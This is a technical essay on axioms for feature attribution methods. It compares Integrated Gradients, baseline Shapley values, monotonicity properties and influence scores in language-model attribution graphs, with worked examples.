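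φⱼ(x, f) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ(x) + φⱼ(x, R).

To limit the last term, suppose there are d features between 0 and 1. Let M be the greatest norm of the Hessian, the table of the model's second derivatives, anywhere in that range. The remainder R is then never larger than d·M/2. If changing the model's output by at most some amount never changes the attributions by more than L times that amount, it follows that

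‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ L·d·M/2.

For a linear model, this limit is 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known weaknesses of gradient times input, such as its tendency to highlight edges in images, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

But the bound can be loose. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient times the distance is (1, 1), while baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2). The distance between these two vectors is about 0.71. The Hessian norm is 1 and L is 2 for baseline Shapley, so the bound is 2, and scores of (0, 0) would also satisfy it.

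Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the condition on L. Adding a ripple ε·sin(N(x₁ − x₂)) changes the model's output by at most ε, but it adds εN to the attribution of x₁, and N can be as large as we like. A direct argument still works, because a model with little curvature has almost the same gradient all along the line from the baseline. So the three axioms favour the gradient when a model is nearly linear, but they allow a much wider choice of attributions when it isn't.

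Taimeskhanov and Garreau also found that small changes to the axioms can make them contradict each other. A natural local version of the dummy axiom would give a feature a score of zero if small changes to it around the input don't affect the model's output. Consider a model that returns 1 when x₁ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. At x₁ = 5, no small change to any feature affects the output, so every feature would get zero, but completeness with a baseline of x₁ = −1 requires the scores to add up to 1.

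### Building attributions from rectangles

Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. They decide what the scores should be for very simple models and use those to derive scores for more complex ones, instead of listing properties that the scores must have.

With two features between 0 and 1, the simplest model is an indicator function, which returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If the rectangle covers x₁ from a to b and x₂ from c to d, then in their example x₁ gets credit of d − c when its value lies between a and b, and zero otherwise. Likewise, x₂ gets b − a when its value lies between c and d. Each feature gets the length of the other feature's side because, if the rectangle covers nearly the whole range of x₂, the condition on x₂ is almost always met, so x₁ deserves most of the credit.

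A fine grid of rectangles, each multiplied by the model's value there, can approximate any continuous model. By linearity, the attributions of the rectangles add up. If we also require that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal attributions, the sums approach

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(x, x₂) dx.

Each score is the average output when one feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), this gives (1/2, 1/2) again.

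That agreement is misleading, because these scores can rank an unused feature first. If the model returns x₁, and x₁ is 1/4, the first feature gets 1/4. The second feature, which the model doesn't use, gets the average of x₁ over its range, which is 1/2. Subtracting the model's overall average output from both scores fixes this, giving −1/4 and 0. The framework allows this correction but does not require it.

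For each feature, a user of the framework chooses positive or negative weights over all possible inputs, and the feature's score is the weighted total of the model's outputs. Different weights reproduce existing methods, including the average output given a feature's value. The weights show exactly which comparisons a score makes, which proponents of the fourth view want people to disclose. Although the framework was designed to avoid restrictive axioms, its continuity requirement excludes Integrated Gradients, one of the most popular methods, for the same reason that the ripple broke the earlier condition.

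### Fixing the question for generated text

Stating the question takes more work when a language model writes text, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that anyone who reports attributions should specify five things:

- the score, such as the probability of a token or its logit (the raw number from which the model computes the probability);
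- what stays fixed;
- the output under explanation, which may be one token or a whole passage;
- the process that generates the text;
- the features eligible to receive attribution.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to explain "noir". If every earlier token is eligible for credit, "Le chien est" may get most of it, because those words help to predict the next one. If we hold those three words fixed and make only the prompt eligible, the credit goes mainly to "black". Treating the first result as if it showed which words in the prompt mattered is what Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy". A developer might make this mistake when a summary contains an invented fact. She sees that the attributions are highest for the words the model has just generated, concludes that the source document played no part, and never looks for the passage that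 led to the error.

Nguyen measured how much this matters with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own answer tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the other 36%. Nguyen then held the answer tokens fixed by giving them their real values in the baseline, as a baseline of (1, 0) fixes x₁ in the product. Both this change and a change of score reordered the prompt tokens.

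| Rankings of prompt tokens compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a token's probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. At any single point, their gradients are proportional and would rank the prompt tokens identically. Integrated Gradients can rank the tokens differently for the two scores because it averages gradients over a line of points, and the two scores weight those points differently.

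Some of the reordering may come from numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the choice of subnetworks can change suddenly, which makes the output jump, and the gradients don't capture that jump. In a test on 60 of the questions, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in output was 121% of that change with 50 steps from baseline to input, and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

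The rankings were still useful, even though the method failed completeness badly. Removing tokens in ranked order lowered the model's score faster than random orders did for 91% of the generated tokens, and the size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. Beating a random order is a weak test, however, and the experiment covers only one attribution method and short factual answers. Nguyen also leaves users to decide which contract suits their purpose.

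### Whether every score has some question that fits it

That freedom worries people who defend axioms. If every score is relative to a question, anybody can justify a bad score by inventing a question for it. For example, somebody who wants x₁ to get 90% of the credit for x₁·x₂ can choose the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with x₁ = t⁹ and x₂ = t, which gives attributions of exactly 9/10 and 1/10. Other exponents produce any other split. All these paths satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and whoever chose one can say that it answers a question about that particular path.

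Philosophers of science have had a similar argument. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that an explanation answers a question with three parts: a fact, the alternatives to contrast it with, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that without limits on the relevance relation, almost anything could explain almost anything. In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the relevance relation is astrological influence, the positions of the planets count as an explanation.

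Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen does limit the relation. Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests select among those, so van Fraassen can reject the astrological question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that this reply gives little guidance when scientists agree on a theory but dispute whether it explains something. The same problem often arises in attribution, where everyone can agree on what a model computes and still disagree about whether a conditional Shapley value explains its output.

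Some critics reject the defense that a questionable ranking is the answer to a different question. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading when a feature that cannot change the prediction ranks above one that can, and they extend this criticism from classifiers to regression and differentiable models. A defender of SHAP can reply that this condition itself comes from one particular question. Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, concede that their axioms don't always settle which attribution is better. For min(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller input while the Shapley value divides the credit equally, and they call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

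The invented path suggests how the two sides could be reconciled. Once somebody has fixed the baseline at (0, 0), the shared axiom of symmetry rules the path out, because x₁ and x₂ play the same role and have equal values in both the baseline and the input. People could still get the ranking they want by choosing the baseline afterwards, which is a good reason to require them to state it before they compute any scores.

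Advocates of the fourth view also accept some shared conditions. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for publishing attributions includes running at least one sanity check, such as replacing the model's weights with random numbers to see whether the scores change. If they hardly change, the scores are weak evidence about what the model learned, whatever question they were meant to answer. Nguyen proposes one test for every contract, which is to alter only the eligible features, keep the fixed ones unchanged, and measure the stated score. With x₁ held at 1, setting x₂ to 0 removes the whole output, which supports the scores (0, 1). With both features eligible, setting either one to 0 has the same effect, so the test does not support scoring x₁ nine times as high as x₂.

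## Whether monotonicity should govern scores or ranks

Even with an agreed question and baseline, a change can affect the scores in unexpected ways. If an applicant's salary rises and the model never penalises a higher salary, most people would expect salary to look at least as favourable in the explanation as before. Axioms that require this sort of behaviour are called monotonicity axioms. Those in game theory and network science differ in what changes and in whether they prevent a fall in a feature's score or in its rank.

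### What changes and what must not get worse

| What changes | Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The function | Strong monotonicity, or consistency | If a feature's contribution to every set rises or stays the same, its score does not fall. |
| One value v(S) | Coalitional monotonicity | If v(S) rises and no other value changes, no member of S gets a lower score. |
| The input | Demand monotonicity | If the function never falls in a feature, raising that feature's value does not lower its score. |
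| One edge | Score monotonicity | A new edge pointing to a node raises that node's score. |
| One edge | Rank monotonicity | No node that was below the one receiving the edge ends up above it. |
| Nothing | Average individual monotonicity | If moving a feature from its baseline value to its input value never lowers the output, its score is not negative. |
| Nothing | Pairwise monotonicity | If having i without j always gives at least as high an output as having j without i, i's score is at least as high as j's. |

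Only rank monotonicity and pairwise monotonicity concern the order of two items. Boldi and colleagues say score monotonicity ensures that "something good happens", while rank monotonicity ensures that "nothing bad happens". They trace rank monotonicity to voting theory, which has a similar principle for candidates who gain support.

Strong monotonicity, the condition in Young (1985), *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, does not constrain how features are ranked. Suppose a developer replaces the model 2x₁ + x₂ with 3x₁ + 5x₂. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores go from (2, 1) to (3, 5). The contribution and score of x₁ have both risen, but x₂ now ranks above it. This is reasonable, because the contribution of x₂ has risen by more. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls strong monotonicity very reasonable but not crucial, and it is not much use to somebody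 who reads only the order. A monotonicity axiom for ranks makes sense only when a change targets one item, or one group of items, and not its rivals. Examples are raising one input value, adding an edge that points to one node, and raising v(S) for one set.

### Raising an input can lower its score

Suppose a bakery needs one bag of flour and one box of eggs for each cake. With x₁ bags and x₂ boxes, it can make min(x₁, x₂) cakes. A neural network can compute this function with a single ReLU, as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The baseline is (0, 0). The bakery increases its flour from one bag to three and keeps two boxes of eggs.

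| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (3, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Adding flour never reduces the number of cakes, and in this example it doubles the number. Yet under Integrated Gradients, flour's score falls from 1 to 0, and eggs replace flour at the top of the ranking. This violates demand monotonicity, and it would violate any version of that axiom for ranks. Under baseline Shapley, flour's score rises, and flour and eggs stay tied.

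On the straight line from the baseline to (1, 2), flour is always the scarcer ingredient, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. On the line to (3, 2), eggs are always scarcer. If we add flour gradually, its score rises from 1 to almost 2 and then drops to 0 as soon as there is more flour than eggs. (When the two amounts are equal, the line runs along the function's kink and the method is undefined.)

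The violation can also occur without the kink, which only makes the drop sudden. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) repeats an example from the cost-sharing literature that is smooth for positive inputs, f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of x₁x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which rises until x₁ equals x₂ and then declines. With x₂ = 2, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are about (0.44, 0.22) at x₁ = 1 and (0.38, 1.13) at x₁ = 6, so the order reverses here too. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of the output, which keeps rising as x₁ increases.

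Whether the reversal is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. At (3, 2), another box of eggs would allow a third cake but another bag of flour would not, so Integrated Gradients ranks the ingredients correctly for a baker deciding what to buy. The same ranking is misleading for a supplier who wants to know whether delivering the extra flour helped.

Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function at (5, 1) to compare the two methods, but the baseline Shapley scores they print, 2.5 and −1.5, are wrong. The output is 0 whenever either feature is at its baseline, so the scores should both be 1/2. Baseline Shapley also satisfies demand monotonicity, so x₂'s score, which is 0 when x₂ is at its baseline, cannot become negative as x₂ increases.

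### Why both methods can be called monotone

Integrated Gradients satisfies symmetric monotonicity, an axiom from *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The axiom compares two functions at the same input and baseline. If the second function responds to a feature at least as strongly as the first everywhere between the baseline and the input, then the feature's attribution per unit of change from the baseline must be at least as high for the second function.

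We can turn the bakery example into a comparison of this kind by leaving the input at (1, 2) and changing the function to G = min(3x₁, x₂), instead of tripling the flour. Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on units, so the scores are (0, 2), as they were at (3, 2). Flour's lower score does not violate the axiom, which applies only if G responds more strongly to flour everywhere. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the original function responds to flour at every point, but G doesn't respond to it at all because eggs are now the limit.

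Baseline Shapley uses only the outputs with each feature fully present or absent. Flour alone adds nothing under either function. Added to the eggs, it contributes 1 under the original function and 2 under G. None of its contributions has fallen, so by Young's condition its score can't fall either. The same reasoning applies to any model whose output never falls as feature i increases. Raising i's value never lowers v(S) for any set S that contains i and leaves v(S) unchanged for every other set, so demand monotonicity follows from strong monotonicity.

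That step requires that the value of a set without i not depend on i, and that the value of a set with i not fall when i rises. The conditional convention can violate the second requirement. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, f = 100x + y, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The score of y is about 16.1 at (1, 0) but −7.9 at (1, 1), even though f always rises with y. Because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, learning that y is 0 reveals that the output is 100, while learning that y is 1 lowers the expected output to 51. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that raising y lowers the output.

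Integrated Gradients cannot be changed to satisfy demand monotonicity without giving up at least one of the axioms it already satisfies. Proportionality is one of the axioms that uniquely characterize it. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1995) showed that no cost-sharing method satisfying additivity and dummy can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity. The result extends to attribution methods that also satisfy completeness and non-decreasing positivity, because they are cost-sharing methods on models whose output never decreases as an input increases.

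Chen argues that the loss may not matter. Demand monotonicity concerns the change from the old input to the new one, while an attribution describes an average over the whole path from the baseline to the input. To explain the change, one can use the old input as the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 2) and an input of (3, 2), Integrated Gradients gives flour 1 and eggs 0, which is what the supplier wanted to know. This works well for comparing two known inputs, but it doesn't help a reader who has two explanations that both start from zero.

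### Shapley values are rank monotone

Suppose v(S) rises by δ for a single set S with s of the n features, and no other value changes. In Shapley's formula, v(S) appears once for each feature. For a member i, it appears in the contribution v(S) − v(S without i), so the member's score rises by

δ · (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

For a feature j outside S, it appears with a minus sign in v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), so that feature's score falls by

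δ · s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

All members gain the same amount and all non-members lose the same amount, so the order within each group stays the same. Every member's lead over every non-member grows by δ · (s − 1)! (n − s − 1)! / (n − 1)!, so no non-member can overtake a member. If S contains all the features, each gains δ/n and the order doesn't change. In this sense, Shapley values are rank monotone when we rank by signed score.

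The calculation is a special case of a more general formula for the difference between the scores of two features, i and j. *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* (Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk, 2022) gives this formula, which sums v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}), with positive weights, over all sets S that contain neither feature. The formula also gives a rank version of demand monotonicity for baseline Shapley: if the model's output never falls as feature i's value rises, then raising that value cannot let a lower-ranked feature pass i. This is because v(S ∪ {i}) cannot fall and v(S ∪ {j}) does not change.

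Moving the scores of S's members in the right direction nearly defines the Shapley value. Basteck and Huettner (2023) prove that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and two conditions on groups, which replace Shapley's additivity axiom. The first condition is that lowering a group's value must not raise its members' total score. The second is that shifting value among the group's subgroups must not raise that total either.

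A feature ranking that satisfies rank monotonicity can still depend on the values assigned to sets of features, not only on the order of those sets. Doignon and colleagues give two value functions that order all the sets identically but produce opposite feature rankings.

| Features present | none | a | b | c | b, c | a, c | a, b | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
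| Second function | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

They show the reversal for the Banzhaf index. Shapley values also reverse, from (3.5, 3, 2.5) for the first function to (2.5, 3, 3.5) for the second. Four sets have a higher value in the second function, and c belongs to three of them, so rank monotonicity would lead us to expect c to rise. For the same reason, switching from a probability to its logarithm can reorder the features, even though it never changes which of two outputs is higher.

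### Ranking by absolute value breaks the guarantee

In one loan model, debts contribute −3, missed payments −2 and salary +1, with no interactions. If v for the debts alone then rises from −3 to 0 and no other value changes, the debts' score rises by 3 · 2/6 = 1 and the other two scores each fall by 3 · 1/6 = 0.5.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Signed rank before and after | Absolute rank before and after |
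|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | −3 | −2 | 3rd, 2nd | 1st, 2nd |
| Missed payments | −2 | −2.5 | 2nd, 3rd | 2nd, 1st |
| Salary | +1 | +0.5 | 1st, 1st | 3rd, 3rd |

The change favours only the debts. They move up in the signed ranking, as they must, but missed payments overtake them in the absolute ranking. Rank monotonicity therefore fails for the absolute ranking, which is the one most people use. It holds if all the scores are non-negative before and after the change, because the two rankings are then identical.

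Listing the features that raised the output separately from those that lowered it mostly solves the problem. Within each list, sorting by size gives either the signed order or its reverse. The debts would still drop from first to second among the features that lowered the output, but a reader would correctly take that as an improvement.

### Monotonicity for words

Demand monotonicity refers to raising a feature's value, but a word has no value to raise. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) instead count one word as higher than another if the model's output is at least as high with the first word as with the second in every context. They use this partial order to restate demand monotonicity, pairwise monotonicity, and average individual monotonicity, which Chen had proposed for numerical features in 2023. They prove that baseline Shapley satisfies all three. It satisfies average individual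 monotonicity because the score is a weighted average of changes in output, none of which is negative.

They avoid Integrated Gradients because it needs intermediate inputs between the baseline and the text. Words can be represented as points in a continuous space, but moving between those points may not preserve the relations between the words.

Their first examples use FinBERT, a language model for financial text. The sentiment score is the model's probability that a text is positive minus its probability that the text is negative, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A statement that a company reported strong earnings for the quarter scores about 0.94, against −0.04 for a neutral baseline. Of this 0.98 difference, 0.95 is attributed to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to the reference to the quarter. When "stable" replaces "strong", the sentiment score is 0.87, and the attributions are 0.57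 for "stable" and 0.34 for "earnings". The more positive word has the higher attribution, as demand monotonicity requires, and both words rank first in their sentences.

These results illustrate the theorems but can't test them, since a proved property holds whenever its conditions do. It's still uncertain whether the conditions hold. FinBERT has to score "strong" at least as high as "stable" in the relevant contexts, and it may not do so even if people in finance regard "strong" as better. For baseline Shapley, the relevant contexts are only those in which each of the other features has either its original or its baseline text, so it's possible to check them all when there are few features.

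Such a check is possible in another example, where a general-purpose language model sorts companies by sector and Chen and Guo describe the lender Upstart with and without two key words.

| Description | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| A leading marketplace | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| A leading AI marketplace | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| A leading lending marketplace | 0.05 | 0.82 |
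| A leading AI lending marketplace | 0.56 | 0.33 |

"AI" raises the probability of technology by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so its score has to be positive, and it is 0.55. "Lending" lowers the probability with or without "AI", and its score is −0.22. For finance, the signs reverse. "AI" scores −0.31 and "lending" scores 0.48.

Chen and Guo then use pairwise monotonicity to explain why "AI" has a larger magnitude than "lending" for technology. The axiom doesn't support this explanation, because it concerns signed scores. If the four probabilities of technology were 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the axiom's condition would still hold. But "AI" would get 0.1 and "lending" −0.4, so "lending" would rank first by absolute value.

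In a larger experiment, GPT-5.2 rated the risks that Silicon Valley Bank disclosed in its annual report for 2022, the last before it collapsed in March 2023. The features were the six sections of the disclosure, and the baseline was an empty text. The average rating over 30 runs was 10 out of 10.

| Section | Mean attribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92 to 4.15 |
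| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65 to 2.85 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.10 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

All the scores are positive, as they should be for sections that describe risks. The top two places and the last are clear, but the intervals of the middle three overlap so much that their order means little. Chen and Guo consider the result a success because credit, market and liquidity risks dominate. But rising interest rates and a run on deposits brought the bank down, and the section covering those risks came second. The model's training data may also have covered the collapse, in which case the rating of 10 is weak evidence that the model can detect risk from the text.

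### Using the sign, the size or the order

A lender that only has to tell an applicant which factors counted against her needs the attributions to have the correct signs. Average individual monotonicity ensures this for any feature whose effect always goes in one direction, and both Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley satisfy it.

Comparing the size of a score from one month to the next requires demand monotonicity or a baseline that moves with the applicant. Even then, a rising score doesn't show that the model is working properly. Chen trained a neural network to predict loan defaults, then added one payment that was 30 to 59 days late to a borrower's record. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, which is clearly wrong, but the baseline Shapley score for such payments rose. The Integrated Gradients score fell, but it can also fall when the model is working properly.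 Neither score could have established the error, which was revealed by running the model on both inputs.

People who use a ranking also have to decide whether to rank totals or amounts per unit. Chen gives the example of a risk model, log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ counts payments more than two months late and x₂ counts payments one to two months late. One more long delay always adds more risk than one more short delay. For a borrower with four long delays and one short one, baseline Shapley gives totals of about 2.7 and 1.3, so the long delays rank first. Per payment, though, the long delays get about 0.7 and the short delay 1.3, which could lead the borrower to think that paying later does less harm. Integrated Gradients gives totals of about 3.2 and 0.7, or 0.8 and 0.7 per payment, so the long delays rank first both ways.

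If Integrated Gradients reverses this per-payment order, symmetric monotonicity implies that the model does not always respond more strongly to longer delays. Chen found such a reversal in the neural network, where payments at least 90 days late had a lower score per payment than those 60 to 89 days late, and concluded that the network should not be used for these predictions. The same reversal under baseline Shapley would not have shown a fault in the network, because that method can produce it even when a model always responds more strongly to longer delays.

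## Whether the network's wiring may affect the ranking

In attribution theory, implementation invariance requires every attribution to stay the same when an engineer rewires a network without changing any of its outputs. But the centralities used in network science depend only on the wiring, so they will often change.

### Function or mechanism

Suppose a bank compresses its loan model, and the smaller network gives every possible applicant the same rating as before. A refused applicant could reasonably object if her debts moved from first to third on her list of reasons for refusal, because the bank's treatment of her and the steps that would get her the loan haven't changed. A ranking that depends on the wiring would also let the bank look for a network with the same ratings and a more convenient list of reasons. Both points strongly support requiring implementation invariance when ranking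 input features.

People who study a model's internal features usually want to explain the wiring itself. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave language models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". They wanted to know whether an internal feature for "accountant" causes the model to write "an". Two networks could write "an" after exactly the same sentences, one using such a feature and the other using a memorised list of phrases. Any score that depends only on the function must be the same for both networks, so it can't show whether the feature causes the model to write "an".

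Implementation invariance is also hard to define for internal features. The axiom compares the scores of the same item in two networks, and the second may have no feature for "accountant".

A weaker requirement still makes sense. Some rewirings change the mechanism, but others only change how we describe it, and a finding about the mechanism shouldn't depend on the second kind. For example, we could measure a hidden unit's activity on a different scale, insert a relay that passes a signal on unchanged, or replace a unit with two identical halves.

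This question matters especially for attribution graphs, because researchers partly choose the wiring. Ameisen and colleagues trained substitutes with between 300,000 and 10 million internal features for the same 18-layer model. With error nodes added and attention held fixed, each substitute reproduces the model's output on a prompt exactly, but substitutes of different sizes will generally give different graphs. If two of these graphs rank a concept differently, the difference comes from the substitutes, since the model is the same.

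### Locality and dummy, and two kinds of symmetry

Graph centrality and feature attribution each have an axiom about irrelevant items. Was and Skibski's locality axiom covers a component with no edges to the rest of the graph, and the dummy axiom covers a feature that never changes the output.

Locality keeps an irrelevant component from affecting other nodes' scores, but it doesn't limit the scores inside that component. PageRank, for example, satisfies locality but gives an isolated node its starting weight, which could be the highest score in the graph. The dummy axiom sets an irrelevant feature's score to zero but doesn't restrict the other features' scores.

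Shapley values also satisfy a counterpart of locality based on the function. Adding a feature that never changes the output leaves every other feature's score the same, because the others make the same contributions whether or not the new feature is present. This covers more cases than locality does, since an irrelevant feature can still have connections. For example, a unit whose two connections to the output always cancel is a dummy, but locality doesn't cover it because it belongs to the same connected graph.

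Locality can also be stricter than necessary when readers use only the order. If we divide each score by the sum of all scores in the graph, adding a separate component lowers every original node's score, which violates locality, but doesn't change the order of those nodes.

The two traditions also define symmetry differently. In a graph, two nodes are symmetric if swapping their labels gives the same graph. For Shapley, two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the function's output. For example, a network might compute f = x₁ + x₂ with x₁ connected directly to the output and x₂ connected through a relay. The features are interchangeable in the function, so Shapley's axiom requires a tie if their values and baselines are equal. But their positions in the graph differ, and harmonic centrality, applied to the reversed graph, gives them different scores. x₁ gets 1 because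 the output is one step away, while x₂ gets 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 because the relay is one step away and the output is two. If the graph records everything the units compute, inputs in symmetric positions are also interchangeable in the function, so the opposite conflict can't occur.

### The influence score

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes of an attribution graph by their influence on the model's next token. They compute the score in four steps:

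1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide each weight by the total weight entering the same node, so that the weights entering each node add up to 1. Put the results in a matrix A, where the entry A(v, u) belongs to the edge from u to v.
3. Compute B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. This equals A + A² + A³ + …, so it adds up paths of every length. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it.
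4. For each node x, add up the entries B(t, x) over the candidate next tokens t, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

(The pseudocode in the paper multiplies B by these probabilities on the wrong side. Taken literally, it would give every node a score of zero.)

The score can be interpreted as a random walk. The walk starts at a candidate next token t and steps backwards from each node to one of the nodes that feed it, with probabilities equal to the normalised weights, until it reaches a prompt token or an error node, which have no inputs. The graph has no loops, so the walk visits each node at most once, and B(t, x) is the probability that a walk from t passes through x.

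This is PageRank on the reversed graph, with a decay factor of 1 and all the starting weight on the candidate next tokens. PageRank divides a node's score among its outgoing edges, so on the reversed graph it divides the score among the edges that originally entered the node. A decay factor of 1 works here because every walk ends, whereas on the web it would let scores circulate forever. Before the influence score was introduced, *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) proposed finding the important parts of an image classifier with Personalized PageRank, which concentrates the starting weight on chosen nodes. It also called the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

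The comparison with PageRank and the proofs and small examples that follow are our own, except where they name a source.

Leaving out the decay is useful because distance then doesn't lower an input's score. In the network for x₁ + x₂, a decay factor of 0.85 would give x₁ a score of 0.425 and x₂ about 0.36, because x₂ is one step further away. The influence score gives both 1/2 when their values are equal, since inserting a relay doesn't change the chance that the walk reaches x₂.

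Normalising the weights makes the score independent of the scale on which we measure a feature's activity. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for B but put the raw attributions in A. Their version resembles Katz centrality, because a node's score isn't divided among its edges before it is passed on. They assume that the norm of A is below 1 so that the infinite sum converges. A graph without loops doesn't need this condition, because its paths have a maximum length.

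The scale on which we measure activity matters more. Let an edge's weight be the activity of its source times the strength of the connection. Suppose x feeds m with weight 2, m feeds the output t with weight 0.5, and y feeds t directly with weight 0.8. If we rescale m's activity to half its value and double the strength of its outgoing connection to compensate, the weight of the edge into m falls to 1, while the weight of the edge out of m stays at 0.5.

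| Version | x and y, original scale | x and y, new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 1 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Normalised weights | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.38 and 0.62 |

The raw version reverses the ranking although the network's behaviour has not changed. On either scale, removing x would lower the output by 0.5 and removing y would lower it by 0.8, so the normalised ranking is correct both times.

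This is a special case of a more general result. Suppose that no edge is negative and that each node's activity is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Write a for activity and w for connection strength. The normalised strength of the path from x through m to t is then

(aₓ · wₓₘ / aₘ) · (aₘ · wₘₜ / aₜ) = aₓ · wₓₘ · wₘₜ / aₜ.

The activity of m cancels, which leaves the part of the output that travels along this path, divided by the whole output. Longer paths work the same way. Adding up the contributions from all paths shows that x's influence is the share of the output that would disappear if we set x to zero. For prompt tokens, this share is the same in any two such graphs that compute the same linear function of the tokens, so the score doesn't depend on the wiring.

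Under these conditions, a measure of a feature's position in the network equals its share of the output. The two can differ in real attribution graphs because they have negative edges and their features have thresholds.

### Strengthening an edge never lets another node overtake

The influence score satisfies a version of rank monotonicity. Suppose the weight of the edge from x to v grows by δ in absolute value and no other edge changes. Let W be the total weight that entered v before the change. A walk at v now moves to x more often, because it goes straight to x with probability ε = δ/(W + δ) and otherwise chooses its next node as it did before.

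Let V be the probability that the walk reaches v, and let R(s, z) be the probability that a walk from s reaches z. The change doesn't affect V, because the walk has to reach v before it can use the stronger edge. It doesn't affect R(x, z) either, because a walk from x never returns to v. For any node z that the walk can reach after v, the score changes by

Vε · [R(x, z) − R(v, z)].

The score of x itself rises by Vε · [1 − R(v, x)]. One way to get from v to z is to go through x, so

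R(v, z) ≥ R(v, x) · R(x, z).

The gain of x minus the gain of z is therefore at least

Vε · [1 − R(v, x) − R(x, z) + R(v, x) · R(x, z)] = Vε · [1 − R(v, x)] · [1 − R(x, z)],

which can't be negative. All the other nodes keep their old scores, and x's score never falls. So x gains at least as much as any other node, and no node that was level with x or below it can end up above it.

The unnormalised version has nearly the same property if it uses absolute weights. Let K be the total strength of the paths from z to x. The score of z is at least K times the score of x, because z also gets credit for everything that passes through x. If K is above 1 and x has a non-zero score, z already ranks above x. If K is at most 1, z gains no more than x does. Monotonicity is therefore little reason to prefer one version over the other, though there is a good reason to do so based on the choice of scale.

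The theorem is about editing the graph, which isn't quite the same as editing the model. If a feature becomes more active, all its outgoing edges grow, and we can apply the theorem to each in turn. But the activity of later features also changes, which changes their edges, and the theorem doesn't cover those changes.

A higher influence also doesn't always mean a larger effect. Suppose x raises the output by 2 through an intermediate node and lowers it by 1 through a direct edge. Strengthening the direct edge from −1 to −2 reduces x's total effect from 1 to 0, but increases x's influence if other nodes also feed the output.

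### Paths that cancel

The most extreme case is a node a that reaches the output only through m₁, which contributes +1, and m₂, which contributes −1. Setting a to zero changes nothing, because the two contributions always cancel. But if the output has no other inputs, every backward walk ends at a, so a's influence score is 1, the highest possible. m₁ and m₂ each score 1/2, although removing either one would change the output by 1. The ranking reverses the correct order, and the score violates the dummy axiom.

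Keeping the signs would give *a* the correct total of zero if we added up unnormalised paths. This doesn't work with normalised paths, because the inputs to the output node sum to zero and we can't divide by zero.

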